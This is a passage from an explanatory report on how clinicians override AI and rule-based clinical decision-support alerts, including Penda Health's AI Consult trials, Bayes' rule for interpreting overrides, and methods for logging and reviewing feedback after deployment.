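| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

For history, diagnosis and treatment, the colour was clearly related to error. Physicians found treatment errors twice as often when the final colour was red as when it was green. For tests, the colour had no visible relation to error, so a clinician who cleared a red warning about tests may not have improved anything.

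Even for treatment, the final colour was not a reliable guide to whether the physicians found an error. They found no treatment error in about 32% of the visits that ended with a red treatment warning, and found one in about a third of those that ended in green. Visits that ended in yellow do not count as unresolved, yet more than half of them had a treatment error. A clinician can therefore leave few alerts unresolved and still make many mistakes.

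The physicians' judgments were also an imperfect standard. When two physicians reviewed the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict. Some of the mismatches between the tool's colour and the physicians' judgment may therefore be the physicians' mistakes rather than the tool's. Such mistakes matter less for averages over thousands of visits than for deciding whether a particular clinician was right to leave a warning unresolved.

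Zero is therefore probably not the right target for the unresolved-alert rate. Clinicians who reached zero may have been so careful that they rarely triggered a mistaken warning, or they may have been giving in to mistaken warnings.

### Better notes or better care

AI Consult can assess only what the clinician has typed, so the final colour could be the same whether a clinician responds to a red warning by changing the patient's care or only the notes. The clinician who prescribed metronidazole cleared the warning by changing the treatment, but another might have kept the drug and added a symptom that would justify it. Similarly, a warning about an incomplete history might lead one clinician to ask about fever and another to type "no fever" without asking.

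There is no evidence that Penda's clinicians invented findings, but by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Visits with the tool were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many times, which suggests that clinicians were responding to its feedback. That response was probably a mix of better care and more thorough notes, but the extra time alone doesn't show how much of each.

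The physicians' reviews cannot fully settle this, because the physicians also worked from the notes. A false but reassuring sentence would have misled them as well as the software. Korom and colleagues raise a related concern about using language models as reviewers. In the physicians' reviews, clinicians with access to AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In reviews by two OpenAI models, the reductions were 22% and 19%. The researchers suggest that this difference may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians had been revising their notes in response to one language model, and other language models may have rated those notes especially favorably.

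Patient outcomes would be better evidence. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could be chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found that most red alerts were sound and that notes and treatment plans improved, but they did not find a significant reduction in treatment failures. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

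Patients' choices can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate medicine. Korom and colleagues think patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinician who heeded a warning and withheld an unnecessary antibiotic might therefore have left the patient less satisfied.

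### Ranking clinicians by compliance

An unresolved alert is a useful reason to ask what happened, as long as nobody's standing depends on it. Penda found the slow replies and the late notes this way. But once clinicians were shown their rank, leaving a warning unresolved lowered their standing, even if the warning was wrong.

Suppose two clinicians each see 100 patients and receive a red warning in 40 visits, and four of each clinician's warnings are wrong. The first clinician acts on the 36 correct warnings and rejects the other four, so her unresolved-alert rate is 4%. The second follows every warning, so his rate is zero. He ranks above her, although she made the better decision in four visits and the same decision in the rest.

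The clinician who complained of red warnings for prescribing injections to patients who could not keep medicine down was in the same position as the first clinician. Penda could have avoided penalising such decisions by having someone review a sample of unresolved alerts before ranking anyone, but this would have taken far more work than calculating a rate.

Ranking may still have been worthwhile. At the start, clinicians left many sound warnings unresolved, and some did not realise how important the red ones were. If most warnings are correct, pushing clinicians to comply will probably prevent more errors than it causes, at least in the short run. The fall in treatment errors is consistent with this.

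The danger is greater for oversight. Penda's leaders felt able to deploy AI Consult partly because clinicians could reject its advice, but ranking discouraged them from doing so. It could also hide the tool's mistakes from the people able to fix them. In the example, the four wrong warnings show up only as the first clinician's four unresolved visits. If she also learns to aim for zero, this measure will no longer give Penda any sign that the warnings were wrong.

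## What an override says about who was wrong

In the example of the two clinicians, the first rejected only wrong warnings, so each of her overrides pointed to a mistake by the tool. Real clinicians also reject correct warnings. If most of a tool's warnings are correct, clinicians can easily reject more correct warnings than wrong ones, even when they are fairly good at spotting mistakes.

### Bayes' rule for overrides

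Bayes' rule gives the probability that the tool was wrong, given that a clinician overrode it. It works like the formula for an alert's positive predictive value, with the override in place of the alert and the tool's mistake in place of the disease:

P(wrong | override) = P(override | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(override | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(override | right) × P(right)]

Suppose 4% of a tool's outputs are wrong, and clinicians override 60% of the wrong outputs and 22% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 40 are wrong, and clinicians override 24 of them. They also override about 211 of the 960 right ones. The override rate is therefore 23.5%, and the tool was wrong in only 24 of the 235 overrides, or about 10%.

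These clinicians are nearly three times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, which is respectable. But a developer who assumed that every override meant the tool was wrong would be wrong nine times out of ten.

The overrides would still help someone looking for the tool's mistakes. A reviewer would have to read about 25 randomly chosen outputs to find a wrong one, but only about ten overridden ones. However, a reviewer who read only overrides would never see the 16 wrong outputs that clinicians accepted.

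A shorter form of the rule shows how much an override adds to what we already knew:

P(wrong | override) = P(wrong) × [P(override | wrong) ÷ P(override)]

Here the part in square brackets is 60% ÷ 23.5%, or about 2.6, so learning that a clinician overrode an output makes it about 2.6 times as likely that the output was wrong. If clinicians override right and wrong outputs equally often, this multiplier is 1 and an override gives no information about whether the tool was wrong.

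*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert is more likely to be a false alarm if the patient has already received the drug, presumably without serious trouble. Yet clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts for patients who had received the drug and 98.8% of the alerts for patients with no record of receiving it. Physicians there said they often expected these alerts and picked a meaningless override reason, such as the default.

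According to the patients' records, in 52% of all the alerts the patient had received the drug after someone entered the allergy. This is a better reason to suspect the alert than an override that would have happened anyway, although it does not prove that every one of those patients tolerated the drug.

### Appropriate overrides of medication alerts

Most research on whether overrides are justified concerns medication alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) put the pooled override rate for drug-drug interaction alerts at 79.8%. The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate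 ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another.

An override is appropriate if independent reviewers judge it clinically justified. The alert can also be reasonable, as it was when the nurse gave half of a 20 mg tablet.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices in the Boston area, whose hospital group had already removed many unhelpful alerts. Prescribers overrode 60% of the remaining alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (about 68%) appropriate. The share might be higher or lower among typical prescribers.

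The prescribers had to give a reason when overriding an alert. They chose "will monitor as recommended" in 44% of cases and "will adjust dose as recommended" in another 17%. A doctor who prescribes both drugs and orders the recommended blood test is logged as overriding the alert, despite following its advice. Such an override is not evidence against the alert, and may even be a sign that it worked.

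Prescribers promised to monitor the patient in 121 of the appropriate overrides, but the records showed monitoring in only 43 of them. Across all the stated reasons, the prescriber's intended action or explanation held up in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Counting only those 214 would lower the share of overrides judged appropriate from 68% to 43%.

The share of overrides that are appropriate also varies greatly with the type of alert. In one study in the review by Poly and colleagues, two pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in 2016 and 2017. Using criteria written in advance, they found 81.6% appropriate.

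| Type of alert | Share of alerts overridden | Overrides reviewed | Share judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% |
| Interaction between drugs | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% |
| Drug or dose risky with poor kidney function | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% |

Clinicians overrode about 97% of both the dose alerts and the kidney alerts. The reviewers agreed with the clinicians in most of the kidney cases but disagreed in most of the dose cases, although they reviewed only 41 dose cases. The override rate alone would not have shown this difference.

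About half of the overridden kidney alerts concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant, and the hospital's earlier in-house system had not shown them. Some interaction alerts had a more obvious fault. When a doctor switched a patient from one blood thinner to another, the software often treated the old drug as still active and warned about the combination.

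The same study gives some reason to trust the reviewers' judgement. Adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) followed 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71).

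That ratio probably overstates the harm the overrides caused. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possible injuries from the drug, and most were changes in the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity. The reviewers' criteria also included the patient's QT interval before treatment, so patients whose interval was already long may have been more likely both to have their override judged inappropriate and to cross the threshold for an adverse event.

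### The randomised trial of AI Consult

The best evidence on overrides of a language model's advice comes from the 2025 trial of the second version of AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51) and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July. The trial added no incentive for officers to follow the tool's advice.

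The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

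Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the difference, presumably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it.

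The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. But in a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool.

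The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts is more useful than the main outcome for judging who was wrong. The panel's physicians rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians did not follow the advice in 232 cases. The panel considered 71.6% of all the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified.

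Only 42 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe or inappropriate. Even if clinicians had refused all 42, these would have made up only 18% of the 232 refusals.

A diagram in the paper gives the actual combinations:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
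| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

Clinicians refused 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate outputs, so 7.3% of their 232 refusals were of bad advice. They refused 40% of the bad advice and 22% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, refused advice was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be bad as advice overall, a smaller increase than in the worked example. The 40% is uncertain because it rests on only 42 outputs, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 27% to 56%.

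The clinicians had some ability to recognise bad advice, since they refused it nearly twice as often as good advice. But they followed 25 of the 42 bad outputs at least in part, so examining only the refusals would have missed more than half of the bad advice in the sample.

In 487 of the 716 unjustified decisions behind the 71.6% figure, the clinician had followed part of the advice. Another 214 were refusals, and in the other 15 the clinician had followed bad advice or had some other poor reason to comply. The figure therefore does not show that clinicians were mostly wrong to reject the tool. The panel considered only 86 of the 573 partial responses justified, so it seems to have expected clinicians to follow sound advice completely.

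The panel was hardly more lenient about refusals, finding 18 of the 232 justified. It judged the refused advice safe in 206 cases, so it must have found at least 188 refusals of safe advice unjustified. If the panel was right, this is strong evidence that the typical refusal did not reflect a fault in AI Consult.

The panel may have judged the clinicians too harshly. A patient might have been unable to pay for a recommended test, or might already have tried the recommended drug, and a busy clinician might not have typed this in. Advice can also be safe but not worth following. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses AI Consult, told NPR that its recommendations were helpful about half the time, and that the rest were less helpful but seldom wrong. If other clinicians feel the same way, many refusals may be due to irrelevant advice, which a safety review would not pick up.

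### Child-welfare scores that were known to be wrong

In the trial, the evidence that advice was wrong was a physician's opinion. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to study overrides of errors they could identify by recalculating the risk scores. The case is from 2016 and 2017 and involved a simple score, but such opportunities are rare.

When someone calls the county to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used public records to give each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that the child would be removed from home was high enough, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

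The software sometimes retrieved zeros instead of the real entries in a family's records, so it displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers overrode the label and did not send investigators in 34% of the cases labelled mandatory, even though each override needed approval. Where the label was a mistake, they overrode it in 43% of cases.

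Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. After investigators visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the rest. The workers evidently responded to real signs of risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers had the information from the call and the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the score. A worker who read an unremarkable file and decided against an investigation would have overridden a mistaken label without knowing about the missing entries.

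This study's numbers are compatible with those from the trial of AI Consult, though the two conclusions seem to conflict. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can guard against a tool's mistakes, while the Kenyan panel thought that most refusals were themselves mistakes. For the mandatory labels, the shorter form of Bayes' rule gives a multiplier of 43% ÷ 34%, or about 1.3. If 10% of the labels were mistaken, about 13% of the overridden ones were. People's ability to correct some errors can justify keeping them in charge even when a single override is weak evidence of an error.

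In Allegheny County, "wrong" meant only that a score differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs. The recalculated score could still be a poor guide to a child's safety, and a worker could have had good reason to reject it too.

### Three ways to judge an override

Expert panels are the usual method, but whether their members agree depends heavily on the task. In the medication studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues, reviewers agreed closely, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97. (Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.) The physicians who reviewed whole visits for Korom and colleagues agreed only modestly more often than chance. The medication reviewers had a much narrower job, mostly checking a single alert against written criteria.

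Written criteria can help reviewers agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the verdict is right. Across the same medication studies, the share of overrides of drug-interaction alerts judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Two of the studies used outpatient data from the same three years, yet one found 12% appropriate and the other, by Slight and colleagues, found 68.2%. Differences between the clinicians can hardly explain all of this variation. A panel that calls an override inappropriate whenever there is any risk to the patient will reach different verdicts from one that asks whether the benefit was worth the risk.

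Panels also usually see only what the clinician wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after receiving comments from a language model. On-site physicians examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. The study also used laboratory tests for common conditions.

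The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice that agreed with the physician's decisions than advice that did not. So their refusals were weak evidence that the advice was wrong, even when judged against a physician who had seen the patient. Using such a physician as the standard is expensive, however, and the physician can also be mistaken.

A second way to judge an override is to look at what happened to the patient afterwards. Outcomes do not depend on a reviewer's opinion, but the outcome of the rejected option is often unknown. If a clinician rejects a recommended antibiotic and the patient recovers, nobody learns how the patient would have fared with the drug. About 98% of patients in the Kenyan trial avoided treatment failure, so a good recovery there is very weak evidence that an override was right. Only five of the 44 studies reviewed by O'Sullivan and colleagues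 looked at clinical outcomes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods for this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. A judge can find out how released defendants behaved, but not how detained ones would have. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

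If clinicians differ as much as these judges, an average across all of them would make it harder to identify the overrides most worth reviewing. A hospital could give more weight to clinicians whose past overrides had proved correct, but it would first need enough reviewed cases from each clinician. Clinicians who treat unusual patients might also look unreliable if they are judged by a standard suited to ordinary patients.

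The third way is to see whether different clinicians override the same output. In the worked example, clinicians were 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one (60% ÷ 22%). Each independent override multiplies the odds of a mistake by this amount. Starting from 4%, the probability that the output was wrong rises as follows:

| Clinicians who override the same output | Probability that it was wrong |
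|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 46% |
| 4 | 70% |

This assumes that every clinician who saw the output overrode it, and that each decided independently. Colleagues who trained together may share a habit or a misconception, in which case the fourth override adds much less evidence than the first. At the hospital in Alabama, nearly everyone overrode nearly every allergy alert, so agreement between clinicians would have shown very little. Looking for agreement can also mean overlooking the one specialist who recognises a mistake that everyone else accepts.

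### When an override is good evidence of a fault

If a tool is wrong 4% of the time, it produces 24 right outputs for every wrong one. An overridden output would be at least as likely to be wrong as right only if clinicians were at least 24 times as likely to override wrong outputs as right ones. They would reach that ratio by overriding 60% of the wrong outputs and 2.5% of the right ones, for example. In the AI Consult trial, they were less than twice as likely to override wrong outputs as right ones. A single unexplained override of a generally reliable tool is therefore not good evidence of a fault.

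An override is stronger evidence that the tool was wrong when the tool does badly on that kind of case. If 30% of a tool's warnings about a particular drug are wrong, the clinicians in the worked example would be right in 54% of their overrides of those warnings, even though their judgement is no better. It therefore helps to group overrides by the exact warning and the kind of patient. Overrides of AI Consult's red alerts in general are weak evidence of a fault, but repeated overrides of its warning about an oxygen level of 95% in Nairobi should prompt someone to check that warning.

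The clinician's stated reason can also help show who was wrong, depending on the reason. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) looked at a hospital where intensive care clinicians could override an alert without explanation or pick a reason from a menu. They chose "inaccurate warning" for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, so they were not picking it automatically. Two reviewers examined the 93 that involved allergies, doses or interactions and judged 61 of those overrides appropriate.

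The clinicians were right to override 40 of 48 allergy alerts, usually because the patient had already tolerated the drug. They were also right to override 21 of 30 dose alerts, but none of the 15 interaction alerts. This is partly because the reviewers counted an interaction override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm. But some reasons for overriding are also easier for a clinician to verify than others. A doctor can check whether a patient has taken a drug before, but one who has never seen two drugs cause a rare heart-rhythm problem has learned little about whether the warning is accurate.

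Even one override may be enough to show who was wrong if the clinician gives a reason that someone else can check. The Boston clinician who wrote that a patient's potassium was 4.3 gave the hospital a number to compare with the laboratory result. If the officer in Nairobi had written that 95% was normal at 1,800 metres, a reviewer could have confirmed AI Consult's mistake without knowing how often that officer, or anyone else, was right to disagree with it.

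## Recording and reviewing disagreement after deployment

A written reason helps only if the software has a place for it and somebody reads it. Two large American health systems have arranged both for their rule-based alerts. Comments cannot reveal mistakes in advice that nobody opened, so a hospital also needs to check some of that advice itself. A working procedure might look like this:

1. The software logs every visit in which the tool ran, and every visit in which it could have run but did not.
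2. For each visit, it records whether the clinician saw and opened the advice, whether he or she followed, edited, postponed or refused it, and the final decision.
3. A clinician who disagrees can type a reason but does not have to.
4. Reviewers read the comments every working day. They also examine random samples of visits, most of which will have no comment.
5. Someone repairs the fault, or asks whoever controls the software to do so.
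6. Someone tells the clinician who complained what happened.
7. The hospital sends the finding to the developer, together with the case that revealed it.

### What to log

For the Nairobi visit, a complete entry might read as follows.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool ran | Yes, at the clinician's request |
| Version of the model and prompt | GPT-4o, with the prompt then in use |
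| Notes at the time of the request | Cough, runny nose, oxygen 95% |
| Advice | Abnormal oxygen level, refer to hospital |
| Whether the clinician opened it | Yes |
| Response | Refused |
| Final decision | Treated for a cold and sent home |
| Reason (optional) | 95% is normal at this altitude |
| Reviewer's verdict | Advice wrong |

Visits in which the tool did not run are easy to overlook, so a clinic needs to compare the log with its own list of eligible patients. If clinicians have to press a button for advice, the clinic can later run the tool in shadow mode on visits where nobody pressed the button. The tool should be given the notes as they were when the clinician could have asked for advice, because the finished notes may already contain the diagnosis.

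The log also needs more categories than "accepted" and "overridden". In the randomised trial of AI Consult, clinicians followed more than half of the reviewed advice only in part. Clinicians can also put off a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease, which fired 1,243 times. Clinicians overrode it in 59.6% of cases and chose "remind me next visit" in another 14.6%.

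Clinicians most often overrode that alert because they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement. This is sensible after one high reading, provided that someone takes the second. The log should therefore include what the clinician did later, over a period that suits the decision, which may be a few hours for a sepsis drug or months for a blood pressure alert.

### Asking for a reason

A free-text box is useful because a menu can offer only the reasons its designers expected, which might not include altitude. But many clinicians will leave the box empty or fill it with nonsense. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which explains very little. They typed something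 in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Making the box compulsory would probably produce more meaningless entries.

### Finding broken rules in angry comments

A student came across angry comments from clinicians at Partners HealthCare in Boston, which prompted a systematic search for broken alerts. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covered the alerts that Partners showed its staff between May 2015 and March 2017, which came from 282 rules. Clinicians had left at least ten comments on each of 120 rules, and 36,369 comments in total on those 120 rules.

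Aaron read up to 50 randomly chosen comments for each of the 120 rules and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. He classified a rule as broken if any alert had fired contrary to that logic, and as improvable if it worked as written but did not account for something important in the chart. A second researcher reviewed each classification, and the two resolved their disagreements by discussion.

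The researchers classified 62 rules as broken, 13 as improvable and 45 as sound. The broken and improvable rules made up 62.5% of the 120 they examined and 26.6% of all 282. The true share may be higher, because they did not investigate rules with fewer than ten comments. However, a rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the result does not mean that a quarter of all alerts were wrong.

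Comments sometimes also helped identify the cause. The clinician who wrote that a patient's potassium was 4.3 was objecting to a rule about digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. The rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word, such as "hemolyzed" (meaning blood cells in the sample had burst), instead of a number. After the hospital fixed this, the rule's alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

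Since few hospitals have time to investigate every comment, Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of ranking the rules so that the faulty ones came first:

- **Comment volume:** the number of comments on a rule divided by the number of times it fired.
- **Angry words:** the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of frustration.
- **Classifier:** the share of a rule's comments that a simple statistical model flagged as worth investigating. Aaron had labelled ten comments per rule to show the model which words, and pairs of words, tended to appear in such comments.

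| Ranking method | Faulty rules among the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | About 12 on average | 0.5 |
| Comment volume | 8 | 0.487 |
| Angry words | 16 | 0.723 |
| Classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

Ranking alerts by comment volume was worse than random ordering for finding broken ones. One likely reason is that clinicians often use the comment box to document something about the patient rather than to complain. An alert that prompts clinicians to explain why a patient is not taking a recommended drug may collect many comments even when it works perfectly. A broken alert may draw few comments per firing because clinicians have learned to close it.

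The other two methods may do less well elsewhere. The researchers had refined the word list using comments from the same hospitals, and they could find a fault only if the comments led them to it. That favours methods that rank by what the comments say. Clinicians might also write more politely once they know someone is reading.

The hospital group Partners decided against the classifier, which took much more work than the word list for little gain. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so staff could read all of them. Partners began sending the team that maintains its alerts a daily email of every comment, with the angry ones highlighted. Reading the comments can reveal rules that have been broken from the start, which counting alerts would miss.

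### Repairs and replies at two health systems

In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022) describe how this daily review worked at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Both also added smiling, neutral and frowning faces to their alerts. Clicking a face opened a comment window, and the comments went straight to the team that maintained the alerts.

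During the study, clinicians left 623,270 comments when overriding alerts and only 2,639 through the faces, about one for every 18,000 alerts. The override box was part of closing an alert, whereas using the faces took an extra step. Comments left through the faces were more often about the alert itself, presumably because the link was labelled as feedback. The researchers give the study period as 30 months, although their dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41.

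The team could not use clicks on a face without a comment, because they did not show what the clinician disliked. The ratings were also much more negative than Penda's. Frowning faces made up 59% of ratings at Mass General Brigham and 80% at Vanderbilt, while only about 0.5% of ratings for the first version of Penda's AI Consult were negative. The alerts may have been worse than AI Consult, but these percentages also depend on which clinicians chose to give a rating.

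A single override comment led one team to fix a faulty alert. The alert was meant to warn anaesthetists if a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker (a drug that slows the heart) in the previous 24 hours. A clinician overrode it, typing that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the patient had received two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often, so nearly all its earlier warnings had probably been false. A team that waited for several complaints before investigating might have left the fault in place.

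The faces were more useful when speed mattered. To make it easier to take a screenshot for a document, staff had changed an alert about a group of antidepressants so that it fired for every adult, and the change went live by mistake. Complaints arrived through the faces within minutes of clinics opening, whereas the override comments would not have reached the team until the next day. The team fixed the alert within four hours, after it had appeared in 2,042 visits or hospital stays.

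Replying to the person who complained can be part of the investigation. A clinician at a small hospital objected to an alert about assigning patients to a "primary team". The reviewers asked why and learned that the hospital had no such teams, so the alert was firing for every patient. They switched it off there. Rubins and colleagues report that clinicians were often grateful for a reply and then mentioned other problems. A reply may also encourage people to keep reporting faults.

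Some faults come from the order in which staff do their work. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert prompting doctors to check the medicines a patient was taking at home. It fired when doctors opened the list of those medicines before the pharmacist had finished with it. Changing the alert's timing would probably help more than changing its wording.

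Comments can also reach the wrong people. On an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, clinicians typed messages such as "please discuss with patient", which the MRI staff never received. Others typed their passwords, apparently mistaking the box for a login field, and Rubins and colleagues had to build a filter to keep the passwords out of the daily email. A label on the comment box should therefore show who will read the comments and when.

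At Mass General Brigham, the team, which included two physicians and two data scientists, spent about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another half hour checking patients' charts. A small clinic could not afford such a team. The study excluded predictive models and drug interaction warnings because the two health systems had not yet set up equivalent ways to collect feedback on them.

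It can be harder to tell how far a fault extends in a language model than in a fixed rule. A rule that omits carvedilol will misfire for every patient taking it, but a language model may misread one note and get the next one right. Reviewers can check by running the tool on similar cases. For the oxygen warning, they might run it on 20 sets of notes from healthy Nairobi patients with readings of 95% and count how often it gives the same advice.

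The reviewers should then give the developer something it can test, including the version of the tool, the notes without identifying details, the tool's advice, the correct answer and the number of similar cases that failed. Penda itself could fix the oxygen warning by adding the clinics' altitude to the prompt. It should still keep the 20 cases and rerun them after every update, in case the fault returns.

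### Which visits to review

Comments reveal only the mistakes that clinicians noticed and described. To estimate how often the tool fails overall, reviewers need a random sample of its advice, including advice nobody opened.

Suppose a tool runs in the background 10,000 times in a month. Clinicians leave its advice unopened 7,800 times, accept it 1,700 times and override it 500 times. Reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen runs from each group, judging the advice before they learn what the clinician did.

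| Clinician's response | Runs | Runs reviewed | Failures found | Estimated failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left unopened | 7,800 | 100 | 6 | 468 |
| Accepted | 1,700 | 100 | 2 | 34 |
| Overrode | 500 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 28 | 602 |

The reviewers found failures in 28 of 300 runs, or 9.3%, but this overstates the problem because overrides make up a third of the sample and only 5% of all runs. Each group has to count in proportion to its size:

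Failure rate = (7,800 × 6% + 1,700 × 2% + 500 × 20%) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 6.0%

About 100 of the estimated 602 failures are among the 500 overrides, so a hospital that reviewed only the overrides would miss about five-sixths of the failures.

The estimate is uncertain because the reviewers saw only some of the runs. The usual 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty from each group, again according to its size:

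1.96 × √[(0.78² × 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.17² × 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05² × 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 100] ≈ 3.7 percentage points

So the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 2.3% to 9.7%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the unopened advice. Reviewing another 100 overrides would leave the margin of error at about 3.7 points, but reviewing another 100 unopened runs would reduce it to 2.6. The reviewers could get about the same improvement without adding reviews by dividing the original 300 into 240 unopened runs, 30 accepted and 30 overridden.

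Reviewers should therefore spend most of the random review on unopened advice, which contains more than three-quarters of the failures and is the least likely to produce a complaint. A wrong recommendation that nobody opens does no immediate harm, but a clinician may open a similar one later. Reviewers may also find good advice that the clinician should have read.

Overrides are still the best place to look for a fault to fix this week. In the example, reviewers find one failure for every five overrides they read and one for every 17 unopened runs. Reading override comments daily and reviewing a sample of mostly unopened advice serve different purposes, so a hospital should ideally do both.

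A hospital concerned mainly about immediate harm has reason to review more of the accepted advice, because mistakes in that advice are the most likely to have reached patients. If a sample of 100 accepted runs contains two failures, there could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 120 among all 1,700. With only 30 reviews, the range would be wider.

At ten minutes each, 300 reviews a month would take 50 hours, compared with roughly 30 hours for the daily work at Mass General Brigham. At least some cases would also need a second reviewer, because physicians reviewing whole visits often disagree with each other, as they did at Penda.

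### Comparing AI results with final reports

Radiology departments can automate part of this work because a radiologist normally writes a report on every scan. Software can compare the AI's result with that report without anyone having to flag a disagreement or complain.

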